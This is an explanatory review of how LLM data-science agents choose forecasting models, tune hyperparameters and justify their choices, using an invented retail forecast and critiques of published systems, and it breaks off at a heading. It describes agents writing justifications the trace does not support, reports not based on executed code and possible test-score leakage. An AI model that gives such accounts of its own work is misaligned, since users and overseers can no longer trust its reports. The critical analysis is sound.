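# Reliability of language-model agents that choose models, tune parameters and explain their choices in data science

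## How an agent builds a predictive model, and which human checks disappear

A data science agent is a system that uses a large language model, a program trained on text to produce text and code, to analyse a dataset. The user supplies the data and states a goal in ordinary language. The agent then repeatedly writes code or calls a software tool, reads the output and decides what to do next, until it has a result to deliver. For a prediction task, the result is usually a trained model, a set of predictions and a short report explaining how the agent arrived at them. Researchers have built dozens of these systems since 2023, and some vendors market theirs as autonomous "AI data scientists".

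A human analyst doing the same work checks it along the way, often without writing the checks down. An unattended agent performs some of those checks, replaces others with weaker ones and omits the rest.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, give a compact description of what such a run consists of. The agent starts from a task, a dataset in its initial state, a software environment and a language model, and it produces the sequence

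(a₁, o₁, D₁), (a₂, o₂, D₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ, Dₙ), R

Here aᵢ is an action such as running a script, oᵢ is its output, Dᵢ is the data after that action, and R is the final product. The trace log is the saved record of the steps before R, including code and outputs. Each oᵢ is only a partial view of Dᵢ. A script can change ten thousand rows and print a single line, and the language model reads only that line.

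### A retailer's sales forecast

In this invented example, a retailer has 156 weeks of sales data for one product, covering three full years starting in January. Suppliers need notice, so the manager wants forecasts four weeks ahead. She gives an agent a file with one row per week (date, units sold, price, whether a promotion ran) and asks for a model and a one-page justification. Nobody will look at the steps the agent takes to produce them.

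Someone must first divide the weeks into three sets, keeping them in date order because a shuffled split would let a model train on weeks later than the ones it has to forecast. Weeks 1 to 130 form the training set, which is used to fit each model's internal numbers. Weeks 131 to 143 form the validation set, which is kept out of training and used to compare candidate models. Weeks 144 to 156 form the test set, which should be used only once, after every choice is final, to estimate how well the chosen model will forecast new weeks. The full series of steps from the raw file to the forecast is called the pipeline.

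*Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists the kinds of feedback that published systems use: error messages, unit tests (small programs that compare an output with the expected one), model scores, comments from a second language model acting as reviewer, a log of earlier attempts, and human feedback. Suppose the retailer's agent has all of these except human feedback.

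The agent begins by inspecting the file. It prints the column types and finds no missing values, but weeks 61 to 63 show zero sales. An analyst would call the shop and learn that it had closed for repairs. The agent has only the file, in which a closed shop and a product nobody wanted look the same. When it cleans the data, it may keep the zeros or replace them with an average, and neither choice produces an error message. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Data Agents* that a mistake in a data pipeline can pass silently into every later stage, whereas a general-purpose agent's mistake typically spoils one answer.

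Then the agent builds features, the columns from which a model predicts. It adds sales in the same week of the previous year and average sales over the three weeks before the forecast week. The shop orders four weeks ahead, so it won't have that average when it places the order. An analyst checks each column for this problem, but the agent checks whether the validation error falls, which it does because the column contains information that will be missing in use.

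The agent proposes two kinds of model. Exponential smoothing averages past sales, giving more weight to recent weeks. Gradient-boosted trees are a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A careful analyst also tries a crude rule, such as repeating last year's figure, to check that the models predict better than it does, and agents sometimes do this too. Training needs little judgement, and error messages and a quick look at the training score cover much of what a person would check.

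To compare the models, the agent computes each one's mean absolute error, the average gap in units between forecast and actual sales, over the 13 validation weeks. The error is 45 for the trees, 46 for smoothing and 60 for last year's figure, so the agent chooses the trees. An analyst would notice that the validation weeks, 131 to 143, run from July to September and so don't test the models on Christmas sales. She might also object that the measure treats forecasts 50 units too high and 50 too low as equally bad, although running out of stock costs the shop more than overstocking.

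Next the agent tunes the winning model's hyperparameters. A hyperparameter is a setting fixed before training, such as the depth of each tree or the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new tree changes the forecast. The agent tries 200 combinations and lowers the trees' error to 41. It stops when the score no longer improves or the budget runs out. Nobody asks the agent, as a supervisor would ask a junior colleague, whether smoothing also got 200 attempts and whether the test set has remained unused.

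Finally, the agent writes a page justifying its choice of gradient-boosted trees on the grounds that they capture the effect of promotions. No step in the run trained the trees without the promotion column, so nothing in the trace log supports this claim. It is still plausible, and a second language model reading the page would probably accept it. *DSAEval* (2026), a benchmark of data science agents, records cruder failures, in which the final report is not based on any executed code.

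### What automated machine learning left to the analyst

Software that picks models existed before language models. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, searches a fixed menu of model types and their hyperparameters for the combination with the lowest validation error. The retailer could have used an AutoML tool for time series. *TimeSage-MT* (2026) names AutoGluon-TS and auto.arima, which searches within a single family of statistical models, and calls the forecasts of such tools strong baselines.

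Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous Research Agents* that AutoML had built-in verification. The search space was constrained and a computer could check success automatically, so the same check usually guided the search and verified the result. In their view, language-model agents took over AutoML's capability without this verification.

This is fair, but it gives AutoML somewhat too much credit. An analyst using AutoGluon-TS would still have had to ask the shop about weeks 61 to 63. Zhou and colleagues point out that AutoML was mostly designed for data that somebody had already cleaned and transformed. The analyst prepared the table before the search and decided afterwards whether the answer made sense. Model building was the easy part to automate. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) reports an earlier explanation,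 that model building is less open-ended than the rest of data science and depends less on knowing the business.

An agent also handles the start and end of the process. Because it writes its own code, it can repair the data, invent a feature or combine two models in a way that no designer listed. This freedom makes agents attractive, but it also means that a validation score no longer covers everything that could have gone wrong. AutoML returns only a model and a score, whereas an agent also gives reasons for its choices, and those reasons can be false.

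### What existing systems cover and check

*LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) maps 45 systems from 2023 to 2025 onto six stages of a data science project. The counts below come from tallying the entries in its catalogue.

| Stage | In the retailer's case | Systems, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Business understanding and data acquisition | What the forecast is for; what the zeros mean | 6 |
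| Exploratory analysis and visualisation | Inspecting the file | 38 |
| Feature engineering | Last year's sales, recent average | 19 |
| Model building and selection | Proposing, training, comparing, tuning | 17 |
| Interpretation and explanation | The one-page justification | 6 |
| Deployment and monitoring | Weekly forecasts in use | 1 |

The stages that depend most on an analyst's knowledge of the shop are hard and thinly covered. Rahman and colleagues cite a test in which an agent built on GPT-4o, by now an old model, recovered about 60% of the expected findings when the goal was clear and about 40% when it was vague. Newer models may do better on the same test, but they still cannot find information in a file if nobody recorded it there.

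Only four of the 17 model-building systems also cover explanation. Rahman and colleagues argue that an agent should justify its intermediate choices, including the features, the model and the hyperparameters, but the explanations they found are mostly about patterns in the data.

It is harder to say how many systems provide for checking. In the survey's catalogue, 24 of the 45 systems, a little over half, have "None" in the column for trust and safety. The abstract puts the share without explicit trust and safety mechanisms at over 90%, but the body of the survey applies that figure to the narrower matter of security, privacy and compliance. Of the 17 systems that build models, ten have "None", though one of these runs unit tests. Among the other seven, three keep a person in the loop, two verify their work automatically and two offer explanations. A system marked "None" may still check its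 own output, as DatawiseAgent, one of the ten, does when it debugs its own code. The label means that the survey found no safeguard beyond such checks.

Ding and colleagues checked what an outsider could inspect afterwards for 24 runnable research agents. They found that 83% had public code, but only 38% had public trace logs or random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's chance decisions so that someone else can repeat them. These figures apply only loosely to commercial forecasting, because the agents mostly do machine-learning research, some work in chemistry or materials, and the survey did not try to rerun any of the code. Ding and colleagues remark that agents that turn data into reports, the group closest to the retailer's, mostly grade themselves.

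Testini and colleagues sorted 19 agent benchmarks by the activities they test. One activity on their list, which they call evaluation, is checking that the result meets the business objective and that nobody has overlooked a problem. Seven of the 19 benchmarks require some of this checking, but none scores it directly. An agent can therefore do well on all of them without anyone having measured whether it makes the kind of check that would have caught the missing Christmas.

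Forecasting agents are a smaller and newer group. *LLM Agents for Time-Series* (2026) covers 47 systems for time-series tasks ranging from forecasting to traffic control. It includes only those in which a language model controls at least one decision in a multi-step workflow. A few do the retailer's whole job. For example, TimeCopilot selects models, combines them and generates the explanation, according to *TemporalBench* (2026).

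Luo and colleagues grade data agents from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5. At level 2, a person designs the pipeline and the agent carries out parts of it. At level 3, the agent designs the pipeline and a person reviews the plan and the outcome. Level 4 removes the reviewer because the system is assumed to be reliable enough without one. The retailer has also removed the reviewer by leaving the agent alone, although in early 2026 Luo and colleagues placed the most advanced systems just short of level 3 and described the research versions as typically confined to curated tools and data.

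### Four questions about reliability

"Is the agent reliable?" is too coarse a question for the retailer's case, because it runs together four properties that can come apart.

A result is correct if the pipeline computes what the task requires and the reported figures are accurately described. It holds on new data if the model predicts later weeks about as well as the report led the manager to expect. It recurs if the same request on the same file gives the same answer, or one close enough that she would order the same stock. The explanation is true if the stated reasons are the ones that led to the choice.

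Suppose there are no bugs and the average error over weeks 131 to 143 really is 41 units. That is still the best of 200 attempts on a single summer, and the error from October to December turns out to be 70 units.

Or suppose the agent picks a tree-based model on Monday and a smoothing model on Tuesday. Over the following year, both miss by about 50 units a week on average, matching the error given in the reports. Yet their forecasts for the week before Christmas differ by 300 units, so the size of the order depends on which day she asked.

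Consistent results can still be wrong. If the agent makes the same mistake in calculating the three-week average every time, ten runs will produce identical forecasts, and all ten will show an accuracy that the shop can never achieve. The agent's explanation that recent sales drove the forecast may still be true.

The reverse case, in which the model works but the explanation doesn't match it, is the hardest to notice from outside. The code is sound, the forecasts stay accurate through the winter and repeated runs agree, but the trees never use the promotion column. The report says promotions drive sales because that is the kind of claim such reports contain. This doesn't affect the stock orders, but the manager reads the claim and schedules six more promotions.

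## Choosing a forecasting model

The retailer's agent chose gradient-boosted trees over exponential smoothing because their average error over 13 summer weeks was one unit lower. An agent can also choose by prior belief instead of measured error. A language model's training text includes forecasting textbooks, competition write-ups and software manuals, so the agent can recommend a forecasting model for weekly shop sales before anyone has fitted one.

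Relying on prior belief saves computing time, because there is no need to fit models that rarely suit such data. It can also account for facts missing from the sales history, such as a promotion planned for next month. But prior belief is based on how models perform for shops in general, and only a forecasting test shows how well a model predicts this shop's sales. A three-year history contains few periods to test on.

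Forecasting agents usually have a language model draw up a shortlist of forecasting models, then choose from it by measured error. A poor model on the shortlist will probably have a high error and be rejected. But if the language model leaves out the best model, nothing in the run will show the omission, because the agent never fits that model.

### Rolling-origin evaluation

A single validation block tests a model on only one period. Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the test at several dates. The analyst trains each model on the data up to a certain week, forecasts the next few weeks, records the error, then moves the date forward and starts again. Each round is called a fold, and a model's score is its average error over all the folds.

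Suppose the retailer's agent makes five folds, moving the date forward ten weeks each time and leaving weeks 144 to 156 untouched as the test set. It measures the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average miss as a percentage of actual sales. The errors below are invented.

| Fold | Training weeks | Forecast weeks | Smoothing, % | Trees, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–99 | 100–103 | 10 | 11 |
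| 2 | 1–109 | 110–113 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 1–119 | 120–123 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 1–129 | 130–133 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 1–139 | 140–143 | 14 | 12 |
| Mean | | | 12.0 | 11.6 |

With a ten-week step, the first fold covers the four weeks before Christmas in the second year. With a four-week step ending at the same point, all five folds would fall between May and September, and the evaluation would again leave out Christmas. An agent that writes its own evaluation code also chooses the step, and a bad choice produces no error message.

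The trees' average error is 0.4 percentage points lower than smoothing's, but that gap could be luck. The differences in the five folds, smoothing minus trees, are −1, 2, 1, −2 and 2, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. The standard error, which estimates how far the mean difference would typically move if the folds came from other periods, is 1.8/√5, or about 0.8. The gap is half that. Without the fifth fold, both models average exactly 11.5.

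The figure of 0.8 is also rough, because the formula assumes five independent tests and the folds overlap. Each training set contains all of the previous one. Even if the folds were independent and the differences still varied this much, a gap of 0.4 would need about 83 folds to reach twice its standard error, a common rule of thumb. At four weeks a fold, that is more than six years of forecasts, and the shop has three years of data.

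So the data do not show which model is better. An analyst could report a tie, average the two forecasts or keep smoothing because it is easier to maintain. But the manager asked for one model and a reason, so the agent will choose one and give a reason. If the trees come out ahead, it can write that they capture the effect of promotions. If smoothing had won by 0.4, it could have written that a simple model suits a short series with a steady yearly pattern. Both reasons are plausible, but the result on the fifth fold determined the choice.

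The choice of error measure also affects which model is selected. If the shop forecasts 100 sales and makes 50, the percentage error is 100%, but if it forecasts 50 and makes 100, the error is only 50%. Selecting by MAPE therefore tends to favour models that forecast low, which is the wrong bias for a shop that loses more by running out than by overstocking. MAPE is also undefined for the three weeks with zero sales because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

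### What the language model decides in three agents

*TimeCopilot* (Garza and Rosillo, 2025) describes an open-source agent modelled on a human forecaster's routine. The agent first computes diagnostics for trend, seasonality and stationarity (whether the series' statistical properties stay the same over time). The language model uses these to propose candidate models, starting with simple statistical ones. It writes down their assumptions and moves to more complex models only if needed. The agent scores the candidates by cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out data, usually by rolling-origin evaluation for time series) and uses the scores to select the final model. The language model then explains the forecast and answers the user's questions about it.

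The available models include classical statistical models, boosted trees, neural networks and ten time-series foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on many series so that they can forecast a new one without further training. It is good practice to use a complicated model only if it beats a simple one, and the retailer's manager would benefit from this.

Garza and Rosillo entered TimeCopilot in GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 24 datasets with more than 144,000 series, where it ranked first overall among methods with reproducible results. The entry took the median of forecasts from three foundation models (Chronos-2, TimesFM and TiRex), at a computing cost of about $24. The result is good evidence for those three models and for using medians, but it does not test how well the language model chooses a model for a particular series. Garza and Rosillo call the ability to question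 the agent's reasoning critical for trust, but they report no evaluation of its explanations, either by people or by another language model.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TimeSeriesScientist*, go further in testing the whole pipeline. Their system has four parts, each of which calls a language model, GPT-4o by default:

- The Curator examines the series, chooses how to treat missing values and outliers, draws plots and describes the trend, seasonality and stationarity. For the retailer, this part would decide what to do with weeks 61 to 63.
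- The Planner reads that description and picks candidates from a library of 21 models. The published prompt asks for three, each with a range of hyperparameters to try and a reason. Ordinary code then samples settings from those ranges, keeps the setting with the lowest validation MAPE for each model and ranks the tuned models by the same measure.
- The Forecaster decides whether to use the best model alone, a weighted average, or a median or similar combination that resists extreme forecasts. It fixes this choice before touching the test data.
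- The Reporter writes up the results, the reasons for each choice, the system's confidence and its limitations.

If the language model selects three candidates from the 21 models, the other 18 never run. Measured error determines the candidates' settings and ranking, but the language model influences the result again when it combines them.

For that last step, Zhao and colleagues say the system should use a single model when its validation loss is at least 5% lower than the runner-up's. In the retailer's folds the trees lead by 0.4 on 11.6, or 3.4%, so under this rule the agent would lean towards combining models, which is sensible for a near tie. In the prompt they publish for this step, they give the language model the individual forecasts and ask for a strategy, any weights and a justification, but they don't mention the threshold.

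The main results come from eight standard datasets covering electricity, weather, exchange rates and influenza. Zhao and colleagues ran the system on 25 slices of each to save money. Its mean absolute error was on average 38.2% lower than that of the best of five language models asked to write out the forecasts directly. Those models were weak baselines, though. On one electricity dataset, GPT-4o's forecasts were off by 184% on average. The system's advantage over three statistical baselines was 10.4%, and at short horizons plain linear regression sometimes matched or slightly beat it.

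Zhao and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. The error rose by an average of 41.8% without the data cleaning, 36.2% without the hyperparameter search and 28.3% without the analysis of the series. They did not replace the language model's shortlist with a search over all 21 models, so the value of the shortlist is unknown. The cleaning result suggests that the Curator's choices may matter at least as much as the choice of model.

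On each of five criteria, a judge compared the system's report with one from a language model working alone. Excluding ties, the system won between 82% and 88% of the comparisons on model justification, which covers whether the models suit the data and whether the report supports the choice with evidence. The paper doesn't specify whether the judge was human or another language model. Either way, these preferences measure only how convincing the reports are.

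The paper's case study gives some reason for caution. For one slice of electricity data, the system combined ARIMA, a statistical model that predicts from recent values and recent errors, with exponential smoothing and a random forest, an average of many decision trees. The combination had a mean absolute error of 393.8, worse than exponential smoothing alone (377.2) or ARIMA alone (390.1). One slice is weak evidence, and the system had to fix its weights before seeing these errors. But the accompanying text says the combination reduced the errors of individual models. It also lists Prophet, a different forecasting model, in place of the random forest, and says there is no lasting trend, while the system's report says there is a strong upward one. The system's analysis of seasonality is also odd, because it cites as evidence a plot that "will help identify and confirm any seasonal patterns".

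*Structured Agentic Workflows for Financial Time-Series Modeling with LLMs and Reflective Feedback* (Ang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) presents TS-Agent, a system for financial data whose initial assumptions about which models will work come from a written library of past modelling tasks. The language model searches this library for similar cases and shortlists models that worked there. It has only five forecasting models to choose from, all neural or linear. It then changes each shortlisted model over a few rounds, picking training techniques from a second library and adjusting the hyperparameters. After each round, the system runs the code and keeps the change only if the loss falls. The best model from this warm-up goes through a longer series of rounds, and the system drops the rest.

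In Ang and colleagues' example, the task was to predict ten US share prices three trading days ahead. The language model shortlisted Autoformer and PatchTST, two networks of the same general type as language models. After the warm-up, their errors were 3.41% and 4.17%, so only Autoformer advanced, and further changes reduced its error to 1.86%. Autoformer may well have been the best of the five candidates, but this run can't show that, because PatchTST didn't get the extra rounds and the other three models got no rounds at all.

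Ang and colleagues compared TS-Agent with two general-purpose agents and with AutoGluon, the AutoML tool, on three datasets. They tried four language models inside TS-Agent and averaged each result over five runs. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which penalises large misses more heavily than the mean absolute error does.

| Dataset | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Nova Pro | AutoGluon |
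|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrencies | 0.277 | 0.206 | 0.254 | 0.249 | 0.223 |
| Exchange rates | 0.0073 | 0.0068 | 0.0069 | 0.0077 | 0.0089 |
| US shares | 8.727 | 8.017 | 7.982 | 8.590 | 8.430 |

With the best language model for each dataset, TS-Agent beat AutoGluon by about 24% on exchange rates, 8% on cryptocurrencies and 5% on shares. It also beat both rival agents on all three datasets. These results overstate the agent's advantage because they come from picking the best of four language models after seeing the scores. Across all twelve combinations of language model and dataset, it beat AutoGluon in seven, and on cryptocurrencies it lost with every language model except GPT-4o. Someone who had to choose the language model in advance could not have counted on an improvement outside exchange rates.

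It is also unclear whether test scores guided TS-Agent's search. Ang and colleagues say the log that the language model reads between rounds contains several test metrics, but their code template also has a separate validation set. If test scores did influence the changes, TS-Agent's errors in the table are lower than they would be on new data, and AutoGluon would not have had the same advantage.

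TS-Agent records a reason for every change it makes. Ang and colleagues present this record as a benefit for auditors, but they did not evaluate the reasons. The loss figures recorded beside the reasons are more useful to an auditor because they show which changes helped in that run.

### Choosing the data instead of the model

The same division of labour can apply to the training data. *Empowering Time Series Forecasting with LLM-Agents* (Yeh, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tests DCATS on road traffic. DCATS keeps the forecasting model fixed and has a language model choose which other series to train it on. To forecast traffic at one sensor in California, GPT-4 Turbo reads descriptions of nearby and similar sensors, such as their city, freeway and number of lanes, and proposes five sets of these sensors, with an explanation for each. The system trains the forecasting model on each set, measures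 the validation error and returns the ranked results to the language model for another round. It stops when a round brings no improvement.

Across 60 randomly chosen sensors and four forecasting models, the test error fell by about 6% on average compared with training on all the available series. Some of that gain may not come from the language model's judgement, because the system first trains a general model on everything and then trains it further on the chosen set, after removing the most anomalous 10% of that set. Yeh and colleagues did not test a simple rule, such as taking the ten most similar sensors, which might have produced much of the same improvement.

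The paper shows several explanations but does not evaluate them. One says that a set contains one neighbour from each of three groups (close by road, close in a straight line and similar in traffic pattern), but the set has five members. This explanation accompanied the best result so far for its sensor. The system passes explanations back to the language model to help it work out why a proposal did well, so an inaccurate explanation of one choice can affect the next.

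### How well language models read a series

In TimeCopilot and TimeSeriesScientist, the language model shortlists forecasting models from a description of the series, so an error in the description may lead to a poor shortlist. For example, the language model may leave out seasonal models if it misses a yearly pattern, or propose a model that forecasts continued growth if it mistakes a sudden jump for a trend.

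Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, tested this kind of reading directly. They gave two open-weight language models (which anyone can download and run) multiple-choice questions on trend, seasonality, outliers, correlation and similar features. The questions came from two collections, one of 746 and one of 2,000. Each model worked in up to three ways: using the raw numbers in the prompt, using Python code it wrote to query the data, or using both.

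The best agent, gpt-oss-120b with both the numbers and the code, answered 78.0% of the first collection correctly and 65.6% of the second. Random guessing would have scored 40.1% and 29.3%, so the agent clearly gets useful information from the numbers and code, but it still makes many mistakes on questions with definite answers. The other model, qwen3-next-80b, scored lower with code alone (56.4%) than with the raw numbers alone (63.5%).

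Some of the agents' weakest areas directly affect model choice. Agents that worked only through code correctly answered 46% of the questions on stationarity and 27.5% of those on volatility, meaning how much the size of the fluctuations changes. Without code, the figures were 28% and 15%. Accuracy on structural breaks, which are lasting jumps in a series, was lower through code (44%) than from the raw numbers (52%).

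Rechtorík and colleagues then had a language model classify the errors. Coding mistakes that affected the result appeared in only about 4% of the code-only answers. In roughly a quarter, the agent had a reasonable strategy but used the wrong method or threshold, and it nearly always then misread the output. One agent, asked whether the period of a square wave changed, counted only the points where the values switched sign and missed that the pattern changed halfway through the series. These percentages are approximate. The model that classified the errors was gpt-oss-120b, one of the two models under test, though it agreed with the human labels about 90% of the time on 36 examples.

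Stronger commercial models would probably do better. Rechtorík and colleagues left them out because their developers hide or restrict the reasoning that the study needed to examine. But the questions were easier than the retailer's problem in one respect, because someone had already chosen what to ask and listed the possible answers.

*TemporalBench* connects this kind of reading to actual forecasts. It has 2,775 tasks built on 191 series from retail, energy, healthcare and physical experiments, and it includes an independent test of TimeSeriesScientist. On questions about the trend, volatility, seasonality and anomalies in past retail data, TimeSeriesScientist with GPT-4o scored 34%, while GPT-4o alone with a single prompt scored 64%. On the energy data, the agent scored 28% and GPT-4o alone scored 68%. The agent did better only on the physical experiments, where it scored 29% against 13%.

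The agent also forecast retail sales less accurately than the single prompt. When the task included a description of an upcoming event, both had a success rate of about 80%, and the mean absolute error was 0.51 for the agent and 0.34 for the single prompt. Without the event, the errors were 0.35 for the agent and 0.12 for the single prompt, but their success rates were 43% and 98%, so that comparison may not cover the same series. The two performed similarly on the clinical and physical data. These results contrast with the large advantage over direct prompting that Zhao and colleagues report. The datasets differ, so both findings may be correct, but the advantage evidently doesn't extend to every kind of series, and its absence was clearest in retail sales.

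Accurate forecasts were also poor evidence that an agent understood what it was forecasting, so a manager who checked only the forecasts could miss errors in the accompanying commentary. MetaGPT, a general-purpose agent framework, predicted retail sales almost as well as the single prompt, with an error of 0.13 compared with 0.12, and both had success rates above 90%. On questions about the direction, volatility or seasonal pattern of those same future sales, MetaGPT answered 9% correctly and the single prompt 52%.

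An obvious remedy is to give the language model better descriptions, roughly as the Curator does. *TemporalBench* tried this with AgentScope, another general-purpose framework, by adding computed statistics and a plot to the raw numbers. On retail data, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 69.3% on questions about the past but fell from 12.1% to 5.3% on questions about the future. On the physical experiments, accuracy on questions about the future rose from 46.0% to 52.7%.

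### The missing comparison

None of this shows whether a language model's shortlist is better than no shortlist. A direct test would keep the menu of models, the data and the computing budget the same and change only how the candidates are chosen. In one arm, the language model would pick three models. In a second, the system would fit every model on the menu and keep the one with the lowest rolling-origin error. In a third, the system would draw three models at random, to show how much of the result comes from tuning any reasonable models.

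The experiments on TimeCopilot, TimeSeriesScientist, TS-Agent and DCATS do not include this comparison. The closest is TS-Agent against AutoGluon, but AutoGluon searches a different set of models with a different procedure, so TS-Agent could win because of its models, its tuning or its shortlist. The comparison matters little for the retailer's two candidates, because fitting both takes seconds. It matters when the candidates include neural networks that are slow to fit or when a company has thousands of products to forecast.

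Relying on a language model's prior beliefs is easier to justify when a text contains information that the numbers lack. If the manager tells the agent that the shop will close for two weeks in November, tests on past data cannot show which forecasting model will handle the closure best. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as Forecasting Planner*, use the language model only to judge how well forecasts fit the text. A time-series foundation model generates several possible continuations of the series for the next stretch of time, and the language model ranks them by how well they fit the text. If the text is irrelevant to that stretch, the language model abstains and the system picks a continuation at random. Once a forecast reaches the end of the period, a language model scores it from 0 to 9 for consistency with the text, and the search uses these scores to decide which continuations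 to explore further.

Nguyen and colleagues tested two foundation models and four language models on two benchmarks that pair time series with text, and they report consistent improvements over the foundation models alone. Because the language model only ranks the foundation model's continuations and never writes a number, it cannot distort the seasonal shape of the forecast, but it also cannot add anything the continuations lack. For example, if a shop will close for two weeks in November and none of the continuations contains two weeks of zero sales, the top-ranked one will still predict sales during the closure.

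## Tuning parameters: language models against classical search

After choosing gradient-boosted trees, the retailer's agent ran 200 trials. In each trial, it trained the model with a different combination of hyperparameter settings and recorded the score. A good search keeps track of which kinds of combinations work and which fail. For instance, if several trials with very deep trees have run out of memory, the search should stop proposing them.

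An agent can run this search by writing a few lines of code that call a classical optimiser, a search algorithm that uses no language model. Alternatively, the language model can read the past scores and propose the next combination itself.

### How the search keeps its record

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) is a classical optimiser that splits finished trials into a good group and the rest, then compares how parameter values are distributed in each. For example, if an agent has run 20 trials with different tree depths, the five with the lowest error might form the good group, and TPE would compare their depths with those of the other 15.

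| Tree depth | Share of the 5 good trials | Share of the other 15 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 4 |
| 6–9 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | 0.5 |
| 10–13 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 (40%) | 0 |

Depths of 2 to 5 are four times as common in the good group, so TPE will mostly propose depths in that range. The real algorithm uses smooth curves instead of bins. It estimates the density of good trials at a setting x, ℓ(x), and the density of the others, g(x). It then draws candidates from ℓ and tests the one with the highest ℓ(x)/g(x). A crashed trial gets a very bad score and is grouped with the others, which raises g near its setting and makes similar proposals less likely. Basic TPE treats each hyperparameter separately.

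CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, also tracks how hyperparameters work together. It draws each new combination as

x = m + σz

where m is the centre of the search, σ is the step size and z is a random draw whose shape depends on a covariance matrix C. After each batch of trials, CMA-ES ranks the results, moves m towards the best ones and stretches C along the directions that brought improvement. It increases σ when successive moves point the same way and reduces it when they cancel out. If deep trees work well only with a low learning rate, the entry in C for that pair becomes negative, and new proposals tend to lower one as they raise the other. A crashed trial ranks last, so it doesn't draw the centre towards it. For 13 numeric hyperparameters, m, σ and C take up 13 + 1 + 91 = 105 numbers, however long the search has run.

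A language model that proposes settings directly has no such summary and must infer which regions failed from a list of past trials in its prompt. After 288 trials with 14 hyperparameters, the list holds about 4,000 values. Whether a neural network fits in memory depends on several of these values together, so no single trial shows where the limit is. But the language model has useful knowledge that the optimiser lacks, such as which learning rates people normally use for a given type of network.

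### The autoresearch comparison

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared language models with classical search on autoresearch, a public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly edits the training script of a small language model. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text kept out of training. Lower is better, and Karpathy's default settings score about 0.991.

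A program extracted 14 hyperparameters from the script, including the network's depth, its batch sizes and several learning rates, and the researchers set the range for each. Every method had 24 hours of GPU training time, with five minutes per trial, and ran three times with different random seeds. The 24 hours didn't include the time the language models took to produce proposals. A trial that ran out of memory scored 100, far worse than any valid result.

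Ferreira and colleagues tested nine methods:

- Four were classical: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC. SMAC is a Bayesian optimiser, which means that it fits a statistical model to predict the scores of untried settings and uses the predictions and their uncertainty to pick the next trial.
- Two were versions of LLAMBO, in which a language model makes those predictions from past trials listed in its prompt. One followed the original paper and the other came from OptunaHub, an online collection of optimisers.
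- Two were agents based on Karpathy's. One could choose values only for the 14 hyperparameters, and the other could rewrite any part of the training script.
- The last was Centaur, a new hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model.

The main runs used Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight language model. Ferreira and colleagues also ran Centaur and the code-editing agent with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the best score in each run.

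| Method | Language model | Bits per byte | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur | Qwen 27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | none | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent | Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | none | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | none | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent | Qwen 27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
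| LLAMBO, original design | Qwen 27B | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | none | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, OptunaHub | Qwen 27B | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Fixed-menu agent | Qwen 27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that classical methods consistently beat language-model agents in a fixed search space. They also conclude that letting the agents edit code narrows the gap but doesn't close it, even with Opus 4.6. The results support the first conclusion much better than the second.

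TPE beat the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 by 0.0002. With three runs each, the standard error of that difference is √(0.0019²/3 + 0.0027²/3), or about 0.0019, nearly ten times the gap. The results are therefore too noisy to establish which is better, and are consistent with a real difference of 0.002 in either direction. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as showing that agents' edits lose to CMA-ES and TPE, but with Opus 4.6 the code-editing agent's average was slightly better than that of CMA-ES.

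The fixed-menu agent trailed TPE by 0.0136, about twelve standard errors, and barely improved on the default settings in almost 290 trials. But Ferreira and colleagues turned off Qwen's reasoning mode, and the agent's prompt asked for the settings with no explanation. The model therefore had to choose 14 values based on a long list of trials without writing out intermediate steps. Ferreira and colleagues didn't test Opus 4.6 in this role, so the result mainly concerns a mid-sized model answering immediately.

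The memory failures are harder to interpret than Ferreira and colleagues suggest. They say that both versions of LLAMBO saw the full trial history yet ran out of memory about as often as random search, and they take this as evidence that the language model couldn't learn which regions were unsafe. According to their appendix, however, the OptunaHub version hides failed trials from the language model's predictions and picks the one non-numeric setting at random, so its 61% failure rate is little evidence about learning from failure. The original design does show the failures, so its 48% rate is better evidence, although it comes from one language model on one task.

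Crashing less often did not guarantee a better score. The fixed-menu agent had the lowest failure rate but the worst score, because it hardly moved from where it started. With every numeric hyperparameter scaled to run from 0 to 1, its consecutive trials were 0.057 apart on average, compared with 0.413 for TPE. SMAC ran out of memory in 36% of its trials but still scored slightly better than CMA-ES.

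### Centaur

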